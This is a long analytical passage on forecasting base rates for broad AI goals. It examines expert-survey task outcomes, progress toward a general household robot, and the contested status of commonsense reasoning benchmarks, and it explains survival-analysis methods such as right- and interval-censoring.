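One of the earliest cohorts of broad AI goals has only four members. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would:

- become world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing
- discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem
- write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value
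- provide the form for most theories in psychology, which would become computer programs or statements about them

By 1968 none of these had clearly happened. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, 39 years after the prediction. It is harder to say when the theorem prediction came true, if it has. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, but a person had posed it, and mathematicians could disagree about its importance. The predictions about music and psychology have no agreed test.

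If we count only chess as met, there has been one achievement in 243 goal-years, a hazard of 0.4% a year. Adding the theorem raises it to 0.9%, and adding the music would raise it further, so the estimate depends mostly on how strictly one grades the predictions. The cohort is also a selected sample. Writers have repeated these predictions for decades because they were so overconfident, and modest predictions that came true on time would have been less memorable.

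### Thirty-two tasks from 2016

A much better cohort comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), for which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers in mid-2016 when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. Grace and colleagues described each task in writing at the time, so nobody could later drop the hard ones or quietly change what counted as success. Each task went to a random subset of respondents, who expected AI to be able to do 20 of the 32 within ten years.

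Two people graded the list in 2023. Levermore (2023) judged that AI had met 10 tasks by February, with a range of 7 to 15 to allow for doubtful cases, and estimated that the respondents had expected about 9. The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, gave dates for 11, adding the high-school essay. A selection of the tasks shows how uneven progress was:

| Task | Median forecast, in years from 2016 | Outcome |
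|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 3.0 | Open in 2023 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | Met in 2019 |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 5.6 | Open in 2023 |
| Beat the best humans at StarCraft 2 | 6.0 | Open in 2023 |
| Write simple Python programs | 8.2 | Met in 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 9.6 | Met in 2023 |
| Explain its own moves in a game | 10.2 | Met in 2022 |
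| Beat the fastest humans over 5 km on two legs | 11.8 | Met in 2026, judging by a longer race |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 33.0 | Open in 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 33.8 | Met in 2025 |

The last two achievements came after the 2023 gradings. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that its theorem prover solved all 12 problems of the December 2025 Putnam contest, eight of them within the exam time. The best student scored 110 points, according to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*. Each problem is worth 10 points, so the prover needed extra time to beat that score, but the survey's description sets no time limit. The running task was achieved in April 2026, when a self-navigating robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to Smithsonian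 magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record*. At that pace it would cover 5 km in about 12 minutes, faster than any human has run the distance.

That makes at least 13 tasks met by late 2026, and the real total is probably higher. For example, current models can very likely translate about as well as a fluent amateur, though both graders marked that task as open. The hardest case is research mathematics, with a median forecast of 43 years. AI now proves theorems that top journals would publish, but the task also requires choosing the theorems, and doing both routinely and without help. Some of the other tasks, such as Angry Birds, may be open only because laboratories have little reason to spend a year on them. The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year of deciding to.

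This cohort provides a measure of survivorship bias in real AI goals. By Alexander's dates, the 11 tasks met by 2023 took an average of about 5.5 years from the survey. Adding the 21 tasks still unmet after seven years gives about 208 goal-years of exposure and a hazard of 5.3% a year, which implies a mean of 19 years if the hazard is constant. Leaving out the unmet tasks therefore cuts the estimate by more than two-thirds. A forecaster who had only the met tasks could not have corrected for this by calculation, because their average time is more than half the seven-year window, which makes the best-fitting hazard for those tasks alone zero.

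Incomplete follow-up also distorts estimates of how accurate the forecasts were. The respondents look too cautious on Alexander's list of 11 tasks, where six came earlier than their median date and three came later. All six early tasks had forecasts of 2026, so any that AI had achieved by 2023 had to be early. Of the nine tasks with median dates before 2023, AI had achieved four by the end of 2022, and only poker was on time.

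Levermore scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and what happened (1 if AI achieved the task and 0 if not). Lower is better, and giving every task a 50% chance scores 0.25. The respondents scored 0.21. They would have done worse if all their dates had been 1.5 times as far away, or 1.5 times as close. Giving every task the same 28% chance, which means expecting nine successes, would have scored 0.22. The respondents predicted the number of successes well, but their views on which tasks would succeed improved their score very little. Levermore's method rounds their probabilities down, which probably makes their score slightly worse. Levermore found that, roughly, progress was faster than expected in text and coding and slower in games and robotics.

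Later surveys asked about the same tasks. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found that a new group of researchers surveyed in 2019 expected AI to write a bestseller by 2034. The 2016 group's answers, combined in the same way, gave 2059. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) kept all 32 tasks in its 2023 survey, including any that AI had already met. This is good practice for a cohort because removing the met tasks would leave only the slow ones. Keeping met tasks also shows that experts are unreliable judges of what AI has already done. Alexander notes that the 2022 respondents expected AI to win at poker in 2027, although it had already done so in 2019.

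### Which list is most like a broad AI goal?

The lists imply very different chances of meeting a new goal within 20 years:

| List | Hazard per year | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell's predictions | 0.4% to 0.9% | 8% to 17% |
| Conjectures, AI Impacts | 0.6% | 11% |
| Conjectures, Hisano and Sornette | 1% | 18% |
| Survey tasks, up to 2023 | 5.3% | 65% |

All of these estimates include unmet goals, so simple survivorship bias cannot explain the spread. The survey tasks have a hazard five to thirteen times as high as the others. Adding unmet goals to a single list changed its average by a factor of two to three, so the choice of list can matter more than adding the unmet goals.

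The survey tasks are the most recent and the most clearly about AI, but they differ from broad goals. Most are narrow, and the organisers chose them partly because researchers could imagine AI doing them fairly soon. Several were also much older than the survey. People had worked on machine translation since the 1950s, so counting from 2016 leaves out decades of attempts. The years counted were also unusually good for AI.

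The tasks were not independent either. Alexander reports that judges credited ChatGPT alone with five of them, so the 11 achievements represent far fewer than 11 separate advances. The 5.3% is therefore much less certain than a count of 32 tasks would suggest.

Whether AI masters the tasks independently also affects how they relate to human-level AI, which Grace and colleagues defined as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. AI reaches a goal like that only when it masters the last task. If each of the 32 tasks had an annual hazard of 5.3% and was independent of the others, the last would take 77 years on average, four times the average for a single task. If one advance tends to let AI master many tasks together, the wait for the last would be shorter.

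## How long has the general household robot been an open goal?

A general household robot would do most of the chores in an ordinary home, unlike a robot vacuum cleaner, which does one. Nobody has built one that works dependably without human help, so the goal is still open. To include this goal in a base rate, a forecaster has to decide when researchers posed it, what would count as meeting it, and how far the robots of 2026 fall short.

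### When the clock starts

In 1964 Meredith Thring, a British professor of engineering, proposed a domestic robot in *The World in 1984*, Nigel Calder's collection of forecasts. A household could train the robot for its own home. It would do half a dozen or more standard jobs, such as washing up, sweeping and making beds, and adapt to some extent to where things were. Companies are trying to build something close to this today.

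A worse candidate comes from the 1970s, when Quasar Industries, a New Jersey company, promised a home robot called Klatu that would clean, mow the lawn and walk the dog. ifanr's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) calls Klatu the best-known robot hoax of the century and says it could not do even half of what Quasar advertised. Klatu suggests that the idea was familiar enough to sell, but a hoax does not count as a real attempt at the goal.

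Organised effort is easier to date. In 2006 RoboCup, the robotics competition with the 2050 football target, added a league called RoboCup@Home, in which robots attempt household tasks in a mock apartment. Research teams have since worked on the problem year after year under shared rules. The latest defensible start date is 20 June 2016, when OpenAI (2016) listed "Build a household robot" among its technical goals.

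The table shows how much the choice matters for a list of only chess, Go and the household robot. Chess and Go alone give two achievements in 95 goal-years, or 2.1% a year.

| Posing date | Event | Exposure by the end of 2026 | Hazard for all three goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Thring's proposal | 62 years | 1.3% a year |
| 2006 | First RoboCup@Home | 20 years | 1.7% a year |
| 2016 | OpenAI's goals | 10 years | 1.9% a year |

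The estimate falls by about two-fifths if the count starts in 1964, but by only a tenth if it starts in 2016. A forecaster learns little from a goal that has been open for ten years, because at 2.1% a year about four in five goals would still be open at that age.

The year 2006 best fits the definition of a posing date, since by then researchers were both stating the goal and pursuing it. But a list that dates its met goals from the first serious description should date the household robot the same way, from 1964. No computer of that time could have run such a robot, so the early years gave researchers no real chance. The same is true of chess in 1950, yet the usual duration for chess starts with Shannon's paper. Using 2006 in such a list would make the household robot's time as an open goal too short to compare fairly with the durations of the met goals.

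### OpenAI's four goals

OpenAI was about six months old when Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk published its goals. There were four, none with a deadline:

- measure progress with a "living metric" that would test a single agent across games, robotics and language tasks
- get an off-the-shelf robot to do basic housework
- build an agent that could carry out a complex task described in ordinary language, and ask for clarification if the description was ambiguous
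- train one agent that could solve any game in the first version of the metric

The founders wrote that techniques already existed for specific household tasks, and that learning algorithms could eventually become reliable enough for a general-purpose robot.

The robotics team's best-known results did not involve housework. In 2017 the team trained a system in simulation that could learn a new task on a physical robot after seeing the task done once. In October 2019 it showed a five-fingered robot hand that could unscramble a Rubik's Cube, using a model with the equivalent of 13,000 years of practice. According to VentureBeat, the best version succeeded in about 20% to 60% of attempts.

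OpenAI closed the team in October 2020, and co-founder Wojciech Zaremba made this public on a podcast the following year. His main reason was that other fields already had plenty of data, and OpenAI progressed fastest where it had data. The team had expected to go far with data that robots generated through practice. Zaremba had also come to think that *pretraining*, in which a model first learns from a large general dataset, made models more capable at about one-hundredth of the cost. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that other approaches, such as learning from human feedback, led to faster progress.

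Zaremba believed in the team's approach and thought a robotics company would have continued the work. The closure is therefore stronger evidence that housework was a slow route to human-level AI, OpenAI's larger aim, than that a general household robot was out of reach.

OpenAI has been rebuilding its robotics team since January 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*, the company wants its robots to help specialists build infrastructure first, and imagines everyone having a personal robot in the long term. OpenAI has had a robotics team for about six of the ten and a half years since it set the goal. Other groups kept working on the goal during the gap, so it stayed open however one counts OpenAI's absence.

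The other three goals had very different outcomes. OpenAI has met the language goal. In 2016 its founders saw no promising algorithms for carrying on a conversation or following complex instructions. ChatGPT could do both by the end of 2022, and by 2025 AI agents were carrying out long tasks from written descriptions. The goal therefore took six to nine years, depending on how capable the agent must be to meet it.

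In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a platform on which one agent could use games, websites and other programs through a screen, keyboard and mouse. It soon dropped Universe for a narrower library of old video games, and the metric lapsed. The games goal lapsed too, as without the metric there is no agreed list of games for a single agent to solve. OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2 beat the world champions in 2019, but it played only that game.

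This makes OpenAI's goals a tiny inception cohort, with one goal met, one open and two that nobody can grade. Someone who remembered only the language goal would conclude that OpenAI achieves its goals in less than a decade.

### Six chores, rated in February 2026

The most careful survey of what household robots can do is Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026). It rated six chores on a five-step scale, based on the robot that did each one best, and counted only robots acting without human control.

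| Chore | Rating | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Commercial use on a full range of clothes |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Reliable success at the first try |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | A robot that does the dishes, storage and surfaces |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Removing the bag from an indoor bin and closing it |
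| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Accurate pouring, and any test on new plants |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | A complete pasta dish or salad, and learning new recipes |

None of the six reached the top two steps, pilot deployment and production deployment. "Validated in lab" is a modest standard, met when robots have shown most of the required abilities in controlled settings with reasonable reliability. The laundry task allowed a robot to take ten times as long as a person and left out anything that needed unbuttoning first.

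Reliability was already high for simple, uniform items. In three months, a robot from DYNA Robotics folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients, who accepted 99% of them. The company Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, but 75% on harder items such as jeans. Rivière and Denain see the main bottleneck as *transfer*, the ability to cope with new objects and places without retraining. This ability matters more in homes, where people buy new pans and move the furniture, than in factories, which can be arranged to suit the robots.

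Some people think speed matters less for a household robot, since it can work while its owner is out. But speed does matter for the laundry task in the 2016 survey of AI researchers, which was to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee. Ten years later, robots from Physical Intelligence and the humanoid maker Figure took about five times as long as a person to fold even towels.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the success rate for household tasks at 12%. The figures for laundry are much higher, partly because developers report results on the chores their robots do best.

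### Homes the robots had not seen

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (April 2025) describes a model that put away dishes, made beds and cleared bedroom floors in homes that were not in its training data. When trained on data from about 100 environments, it performed nearly as well as a version that had also trained in the test homes. The company called the model "far from perfect" and said it often made mistakes.

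Its success rates are averages over parts of a task, such as the share of objects that end up in the right place. When told to move particular objects of unfamiliar kinds into a drawer, the model succeeded 94% of the time. A robot can score that high and still leave many chores unfinished. If it had a 94% chance of putting away each of 14 toys on a floor, it would clear them all only 42% of the time.

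Figure used the stricter measure in a test it published on 17 September 2026. Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In them, a humanoid robot running a new model, Helix 2.5, tidied toys, folded towels and made beds. Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, gives the counts:

| Chore | What counted as success | With pretraining | Without |
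|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Fold towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Make the bed | Pillows and duvet corners at the top, duvet spread flat | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Total | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure rounds the last number to 9% in its own text. There was no partial credit, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The robot had one minute for each toy and three for each towel.

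Both versions of the model had the same design and the same training on the three chores. The only difference was that one had first learned from Index, Figure's collection of videos of people going about everyday activities, so the comparison is good evidence that the pretraining caused the improvement. If the failures are independent, the 40% for toys implies about 94% for each toy, which fits the earlier arithmetic. Physical Intelligence's robot, at 94%, and Figure's, at 40%, may therefore be broadly similar in skill, though the tasks were different.

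Figure calls the result "zero-shot", a term that usually means doing something without any training examples of it. Here it applied only to the homes and objects. Figure had collected no data in the 30 homes, and had checked that the toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the training data for the chores. But the robot had practised all three chores elsewhere, and Figure adapted the model separately for each one, so no single version did all three. Folding towels in a strange house without training there is a real advance, but the test does not show that the robot could do a fourth chore. Tencent Technology's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that Figure says the result does not mean general-purpose humanoids are a solved problem.

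Physical Intelligence's later model, *π0.7* (2026), provides better evidence about untrained chores. A robot running the model tried to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, although the company had collected no demonstrations of the task. Given only the instruction, it did part of the job after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The model also folded laundry on a pair of industrial arms for which it had no folding data, and it succeeded as often as experienced human operators did on their first attempt with those arms.

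### Robots on sale

The company 1X sells a humanoid household robot called NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month. Its sale could lead someone compiling milestones to record the goal as met, although the robot reportedly still relies on human operators. *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reported in July that NEO was due in American homes at the end of 2026 and that human operators would control it at first. In late October, Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still described NEO as controlled by an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset. According to ifanr, operators take over for almost anything moderately complicated, such as fetching water from the fridge, loading the dishwasher or folding a sweater.

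A remotely controlled NEO does not meet the goal, because a person perceives and decides for it. It does suggest that the robot's body is good enough for many chores and that the missing part is mostly software. 1X trains its models on recordings of its operators at work, which may help make remote control unnecessary.

Sales figures are also a poor guide. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoid robots were installed worldwide in 2025. Only a few thousand were working, and buyers wanted most of the rest for entertainment.

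### What would count as success

OpenAI's phrase "basic housework" is too vague to settle whether the goal has been met. A stricter criterion could require a robot that the public can buy to succeed at least 90% of the time on each of Epoch AI's six chores, without a remote operator, in homes where its developer has collected no data. The 90% threshold is based on Rivière and Denain's estimate that a robot that folded laundry and cleaned more reliably than that would open up a large consumer market, even at around $20,000.

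A household needs several chores done on the same day, and a robot with a 56% success rate would usually fail at least one of them. If each chore succeeds independently 56% of the time, the chance that three chores all succeed is 0.56 × 0.56 × 0.56, or about 18%.

| Success rate per chore | All three chores succeed | All six chores succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 18% | 3% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% |
| 98% | 94% | 89% |

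Multiplying Helix 2.5's separate success rates for toys, towels and beds gives a 17% chance of completing all three chores. The true figure could be higher, because some homes are probably harder than others, so failures would tend to occur together. But it cannot exceed 40%, the rate for tidying toys alone. Even the proposed criterion is lenient by this measure, since a robot that only just met it would finish all six chores on about half of days.

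Figure's test could still be too strict in another way, because a robot fails it by leaving one toy on the floor, even if it has saved its owner most of the work. The robot can also retry a failed chore. If each attempt independently has a 56% chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed 81% of the time, provided that somebody notices the first failure. A generous judge could therefore decide that Figure's robot did "basic housework" in September 2026.

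Whether Figure has met the goal affects the base rate more than whether the goal was posed in 2006 or 2016. With a start in 2006, chess, Go and the household robot give a hazard of 1.7% a year if the robot is still an open goal, and 2.6% if Figure has just met it. The stricter criterion, under which the goal is still open, is better because it describes what people originally wanted, and because Figure tested only three chores, none of which involved a kitchen.

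### Is the goal getting closer?

The strongest sign that the hazard is rising is that robotics no longer lacks data the way it did when OpenAI gave up. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, people were uploading 30 minutes of video to its dataset every second. The jump from 8% to 56% shows that such videos can help a robot in places it has never been.

More data may help further. Figure trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, the largest eight times the smallest, and their errors in predicting the robot's next movement fell smoothly with each doubling. The largest model's error was very close to what the smaller models' results implied. However, a steady fall in prediction error need not produce a steady rise in finished chores.

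Progress within 2026 was also quick. *Introducing Helix 02* describes how Figure's previous model unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes without help in January. That model had learned from data collected where it would work. By September, Figure no longer needed data from the homes where its robots would work, and Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, reports that Helix 2.5 needed half as much task-specific data as the earlier model did for a comparable behaviour.

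Progress in general AI models could help too. Anthropic found that newer models are better at supervising the software that moves a robot arm and at recognising when a proposed action will fail. Supervision by the strongest models helped on tasks the software could not do alone, but even their supervision made results slightly worse on tasks it could already do.

These signs deserve some caution because they come mostly from companies with robots to sell, and because people have long expected household robots to arrive soon. Thring, for example, was writing in 1964 about the world of 1984. But developers have now measured success on whole chores in unfamiliar homes, which provides a baseline for judging later models.

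The household robot should therefore be counted in a base rate as an open, right-censored goal posed in 2006, with 20 years of exposure. If the list dates goals from their first serious description, the exposure should be 62 years. In either case, assuming a constant hazard gives the years when robots had almost no useful training data the same weight as 2026, so it probably understates the chance that somebody will meet the goal in the next few years.

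## Has robust commonsense reasoning been achieved?

Commonsense reasoning is the ability to draw the everyday conclusions that people draw without effort, such as that a dropped glass will probably break. Success is harder to judge here than for housework because researchers have restated the goal several times since the 1950s, each time with a different idea of success. AI has met some versions of the goal.

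### From the advice taker to Winograd schemas

McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* says that a program has common sense if it works out, unprompted, "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of new information and what it already knows. McCarthy proposed a program called the advice taker, which people would instruct in declarative sentences. In the main example, the program knows that somebody is at a desk at home, has a car there and wants to get to the airport. It should work out that the person needs to walk to the car and drive to the airport.

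McCarthy and Minsky cite the paper as a talk at a conference in Teddington, England, on 24–27 November 1958, and the proceedings came out in 1959. The bigger problem for a forecaster is that the phrase "sufficiently wide" sets no threshold. In the discussion after the talk, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel doubted that a machine holding millions of facts could pick out the ones it needed.

In 1984 Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project to give computers commonsense knowledge by hand. His team wrote everyday facts, such as that a person has to be awake to eat, in a formal language and built software to reason from them. They planned to do this for about ten years, until Cyc knew enough to learn the rest by reading. Cyc did not reach that point on schedule, and its developers were still adding knowledge by hand decades later.

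The Winograd Schema Challenge was the first version with a score. The computer scientist Hector Levesque devised it in 2010 and published it in 2011, naming it after an example by Terry Winograd from 1972. Levesque's best-known question starts from this sentence:

"The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large."

The program has to work out what "it" refers to. People answer "the trophy" at once. If "small" replaces "large", the answer changes to the suitcase. Each schema is a pair of sentences like this, and the test uses one of the two at random. A program that always picks the nearest noun will be right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so its expected score is 50%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) puts human accuracy at around 95%. An AI system would have to score close to 100% to count as human-level.

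### How AI passed the test

For several years the test looked hard. Six systems entered the only competition, in 2016, and the best scored 58% on 60 pronoun questions. Most of the others relied on knowledge specific to the published examples and did no better than guessing on new ones. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the original set, 57.1%, to 2018. Scores then rose quickly. Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5% on the standard 273 sentences in May 2019, and another group reached 90.1% that November. Both groups used language models trained on large amounts of text and then on similar pronoun questions.

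A score of 90.1% is 246 correct answers out of 273, slightly below the 259 or so that a person with 95% accuracy would get. Kocijan and colleagues accept that AI has largely overcome the challenge, but not that the result shows common sense. Their acceptance of the first point is notable because two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped Levesque develop the test.

Some of their reasons concern the questions. An earlier check found that word associations gave away the answer to 37 of the 273. In one of these, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, and roofs are repaired far more often than trees. But these questions can't explain much of the score. Even if the 2019 system got all 37 right, it scored 209 out of 236, or 89%, on the rest. Another group found that accuracy dropped significantly when they graded more strictly and controlled for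 such cues and for knowledge leaking from the training data. That is stronger evidence, but it applies to systems with special training for the task.

They argue more generally that the designers had assumed a computer would need common sense to resolve pronouns because people seem to use it. A model trained on pronoun questions may have learned that large things don't fit into small containers, yet be unable to use that fact to pack a suitcase. The schemas also cover a narrow range and include almost nothing about what one person believes another knows.

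Several people had raised similar objections much earlier. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would attract clever brute-force techniques that solved it without any understanding. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, thought a smart graduate student could probably solve it with the right resources, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5%.

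### Harder questions

*WinoGrande* (2019) tried to repair the test with about 44,000 new questions written by paid crowdworkers. Its makers warned that models might be getting existing questions right for the wrong reasons, so they filtered out questions that seemed too easy. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) explains how the filter works:

- A language model converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its content.
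- Many simple classifiers each learn to answer the questions from a random subset of these lists.
- The filter discards questions that more than 75% of the classifiers answer correctly, up to a set number at a time.
- The process repeats, and in the end 12,282 questions remain.

The best model at the time scored 79.1% on the filtered test and people scored 94%, according to *WinoWhat* (2025), which also lists GPT-4 at 87.5% in 2023. The filter made the test harder, but it doesn't separate questions that are easy because of a stray cue from those that are easy because the language model has learned the relevant fact. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) raises this worry about such filters in its title. Kocijan and colleagues object instead that many of the crowdworkers' questions are flawed and don't follow Levesque's rules.

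*WinoGrande* also recommended replacing fixed tests with ones whose questions evolve along with AI. That is sensible for guiding research, but the criterion for success then changes by design.

By 2022, Davis's collection contained 157 commonsense benchmarks. Well-known ones cover how everyday events are likely to continue, why people act as they do, and how to use ordinary objects. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) notes that four of the most widely used assume that answering correctly requires information missing from the question. Levesque's test relied on much the same assumption.

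### What the models of 2026 can do

SimpleBench tests everyday reasoning about space, time and social situations, and includes trick questions. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* entry describes 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, and a score averaged over five runs. The plain-text questions were meant to be easy for people and hard for the models of the day.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
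| 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% |
| 11 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
| 8 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |
| | Average of nine people | 83.7% |

The June score comes from a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko, and the September one from a copy of the leaderboard in Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 86.5%, just behind Claude Fable 5.1.

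The best models have therefore passed the human average, but that average is imprecise. The nine people answered around 25 questions each, which gives a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points even if every answer is independent, so the models' 2.9-point lead could easily be due to chance. Tabbit (2026) reports that the highest individual human score was 95.4%, so a criterion that required AI to match the best person would still be unmet. The best models now seem about as good as an ordinary person at these questions.

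Models did worse on other tests from 2026. *BrainBench* (2026) collected 100 brainteasers, each aimed at a specific kind of mistake, and in March the best of eight frontier models got 80.3% of them right. On the hardest categories the models averaged 40%. Those models are now out of date, and the best SimpleBench score has since risen by several points, so the BrainBench results probably understate what today's models can do.

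The most useful recent evidence on robustness is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study that tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, some with images. The questions come in families of four, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes as one original and three variations with different wording, objects or layout. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated runs and all the variations in a family, they averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

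Some of that drop comes from multiplying probabilities. Someone with an independent 97% chance of getting each of four questions right will get all four right only 89% of the time. People make slips too, and Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that a majority of people can do, which is a much lower standard than getting them right every time.

The exam is a limited test of common sense for two reasons. Only four of its 136 families test commonsense and physical reasoning, and another two test causal reasoning. Most of the others cover skills such as counting, following formatting rules and reading images. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The exam also included an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in May or June 2026, so it leaves out questions that all five reliably got right.

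Models also have trouble with everyday reasoning about images. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives examples from a test of the things people notice in a picture without trying. One question is whether two more books would fit on a long shelf of law journals, which has enough gaps to hold them. In another photograph, an aircraft's open access panels suggest that the people around it are crew and not visitors. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 got both questions wrong on all three attempts, and all gave the same wrong answer. These repeated errors suggest that the models consistently miss something. But Elorian picked these examples to show failures, so they can't be used to estimate how common the failures are.

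In late 2026, the best models handle everyday situations described in words about as well as an average person. They make occasional elementary mistakes, which makes them less dependable on tasks that require many correct answers in a row. They are clearly weaker at interpreting scenes.

### Did AI meet the goal, or did critics move it?

Someone who thinks AI has met the goal can point out that current models draw a very wide range of immediate consequences from what people tell them, as McCarthy required, and can usually find the relevant facts, which was Bar-Hillel's concern. The Winograd challenge's proponents concluded that it was an inadequate test only after AI came close to human accuracy on it. Kocijan and colleagues suggested replacing it with free-form questions about long documents, or new tasks that a system must carry out from verbal instructions. AI models now do both every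 day. Newer tests use questions that models have already failed, so they will show a shortfall as long as people can find enough of those questions to fill a test.

On the other reading, AI has met only a proxy for the goal. Levesque's challenge rested partly on the prediction that a computer would need common sense to pass, and the systems of 2019 showed that the prediction was wrong. Hofstadter and others had raised this objection when no program could beat guessing, so it was not a reaction to the 2019 results. Robustness is also reasonable to want, because a household robot that misjudges one time in twenty whether a plate will fit on a shelf will break many plates.

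The proxy argument was clearly right in 2019, when a system could resolve 90% of pronouns correctly on a test and do little else that required common sense. It is much weaker now, because the models that pass these tests can also hold conversations, explain their answers and plan. AI arguably met McCarthy's goal for written language at some point in the 2020s. Whether it has robust common sense, meaning that it handles everyday situations as reliably as people do in both words and images, is still an open question. The remaining gap is small enough that the answer may soon depend on how reliable people are on the same questions.

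### One goal, four possible entries

These disagreements affect a base rate directly. Chess and Go alone give a hazard of 2.1% a year, and a forecaster could add common sense to them in at least four ways:

| Goal | Posing date | Outcome | Hazard for all three goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the Winograd challenge | 2011 | Met after 8 years | 2.9% a year |
| Common sense, if the Winograd result counts | 1959 | Met after 60 years | 1.9% a year |
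| Common sense, met at some point since then | 1959 | Met after 60 to 67 years | 1.9% a year |
| Robust common sense | 1959 | Open after 67 years | 1.2% a year |

The 60-year entry is the least defensible, although it looks the most precise. Its start date comes from McCarthy's broad goal and its end date from Levesque's narrow one, so it does not measure how long researchers took to achieve either.

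The entry of 60 to 67 years is *interval-censored*, meaning that the forecaster knows only that researchers met the goal between two dates. Medical studies often have data like this, such as when a patient tests negative for an infection in January and positive in June. In AI, the best score on SimpleBench was below the human average on 11 June 2026 and above it on 8 September, so a model first passed that average during those 89 days.

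Estimating a hazard from such data is straightforward. If S(t) is the survival function, the probability that researchers meet a goal between ages L and R is S(L) − S(R). With a constant hazard h, common sense therefore contributes

exp(−60h) − exp(−67h)

to the calculation, whereas a goal still open at 67 years contributes exp(−67h). Multiplying the contributions of all three goals and choosing the h that makes the product largest gives 1.9% a year, almost exactly as if researchers had met the goal halfway through the interval. Uncertainty about the date makes almost no difference here. Deciding that the goal is still open cuts the estimate by about a third.

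Dates matter more when the interval is long compared with the durations. For example, if someone had graded the tasks from the 2016 survey of AI researchers only once, in early 2023, and used that as the date of every success, each task that AI had achieved would have a duration of about seven years. With Alexander's dates, the average was about 5.5 years.

Interval censoring can handle a missing date, but it assumes that the criterion stayed the same, and the criterion for common sense changed. The range of 60 to 67 years mostly reflects disagreement about what counts as robust commonsense reasoning, which no statistical method can settle.

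Anyone compiling a list of AI goals should therefore record a fixed criterion for each goal and the date it was written. The criterion should specify the test, the required score and the people used for comparison. If researchers later propose a better test, the compiler should add a new entry for it and leave the old one unchanged.

The date matters because people can write criteria to fit results they already know. A criterion starts out open if it is based on what models currently fail at, and met if it is based on what they have just achieved. The date also determines how many years of exposure to count. No model could have passed SimpleBench in 1990, because its questions did not exist, and the authors chose questions that were still hard for AI in 2024. Counting from 1959 would add 65 years in which success was impossible. Epidemiologists call this *immortal time*, after studies that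 credit a treatment with years that patients had to survive to receive it. On a list of fixed criteria, SimpleBench should therefore have a posing date of 2024 and a duration of about two years.

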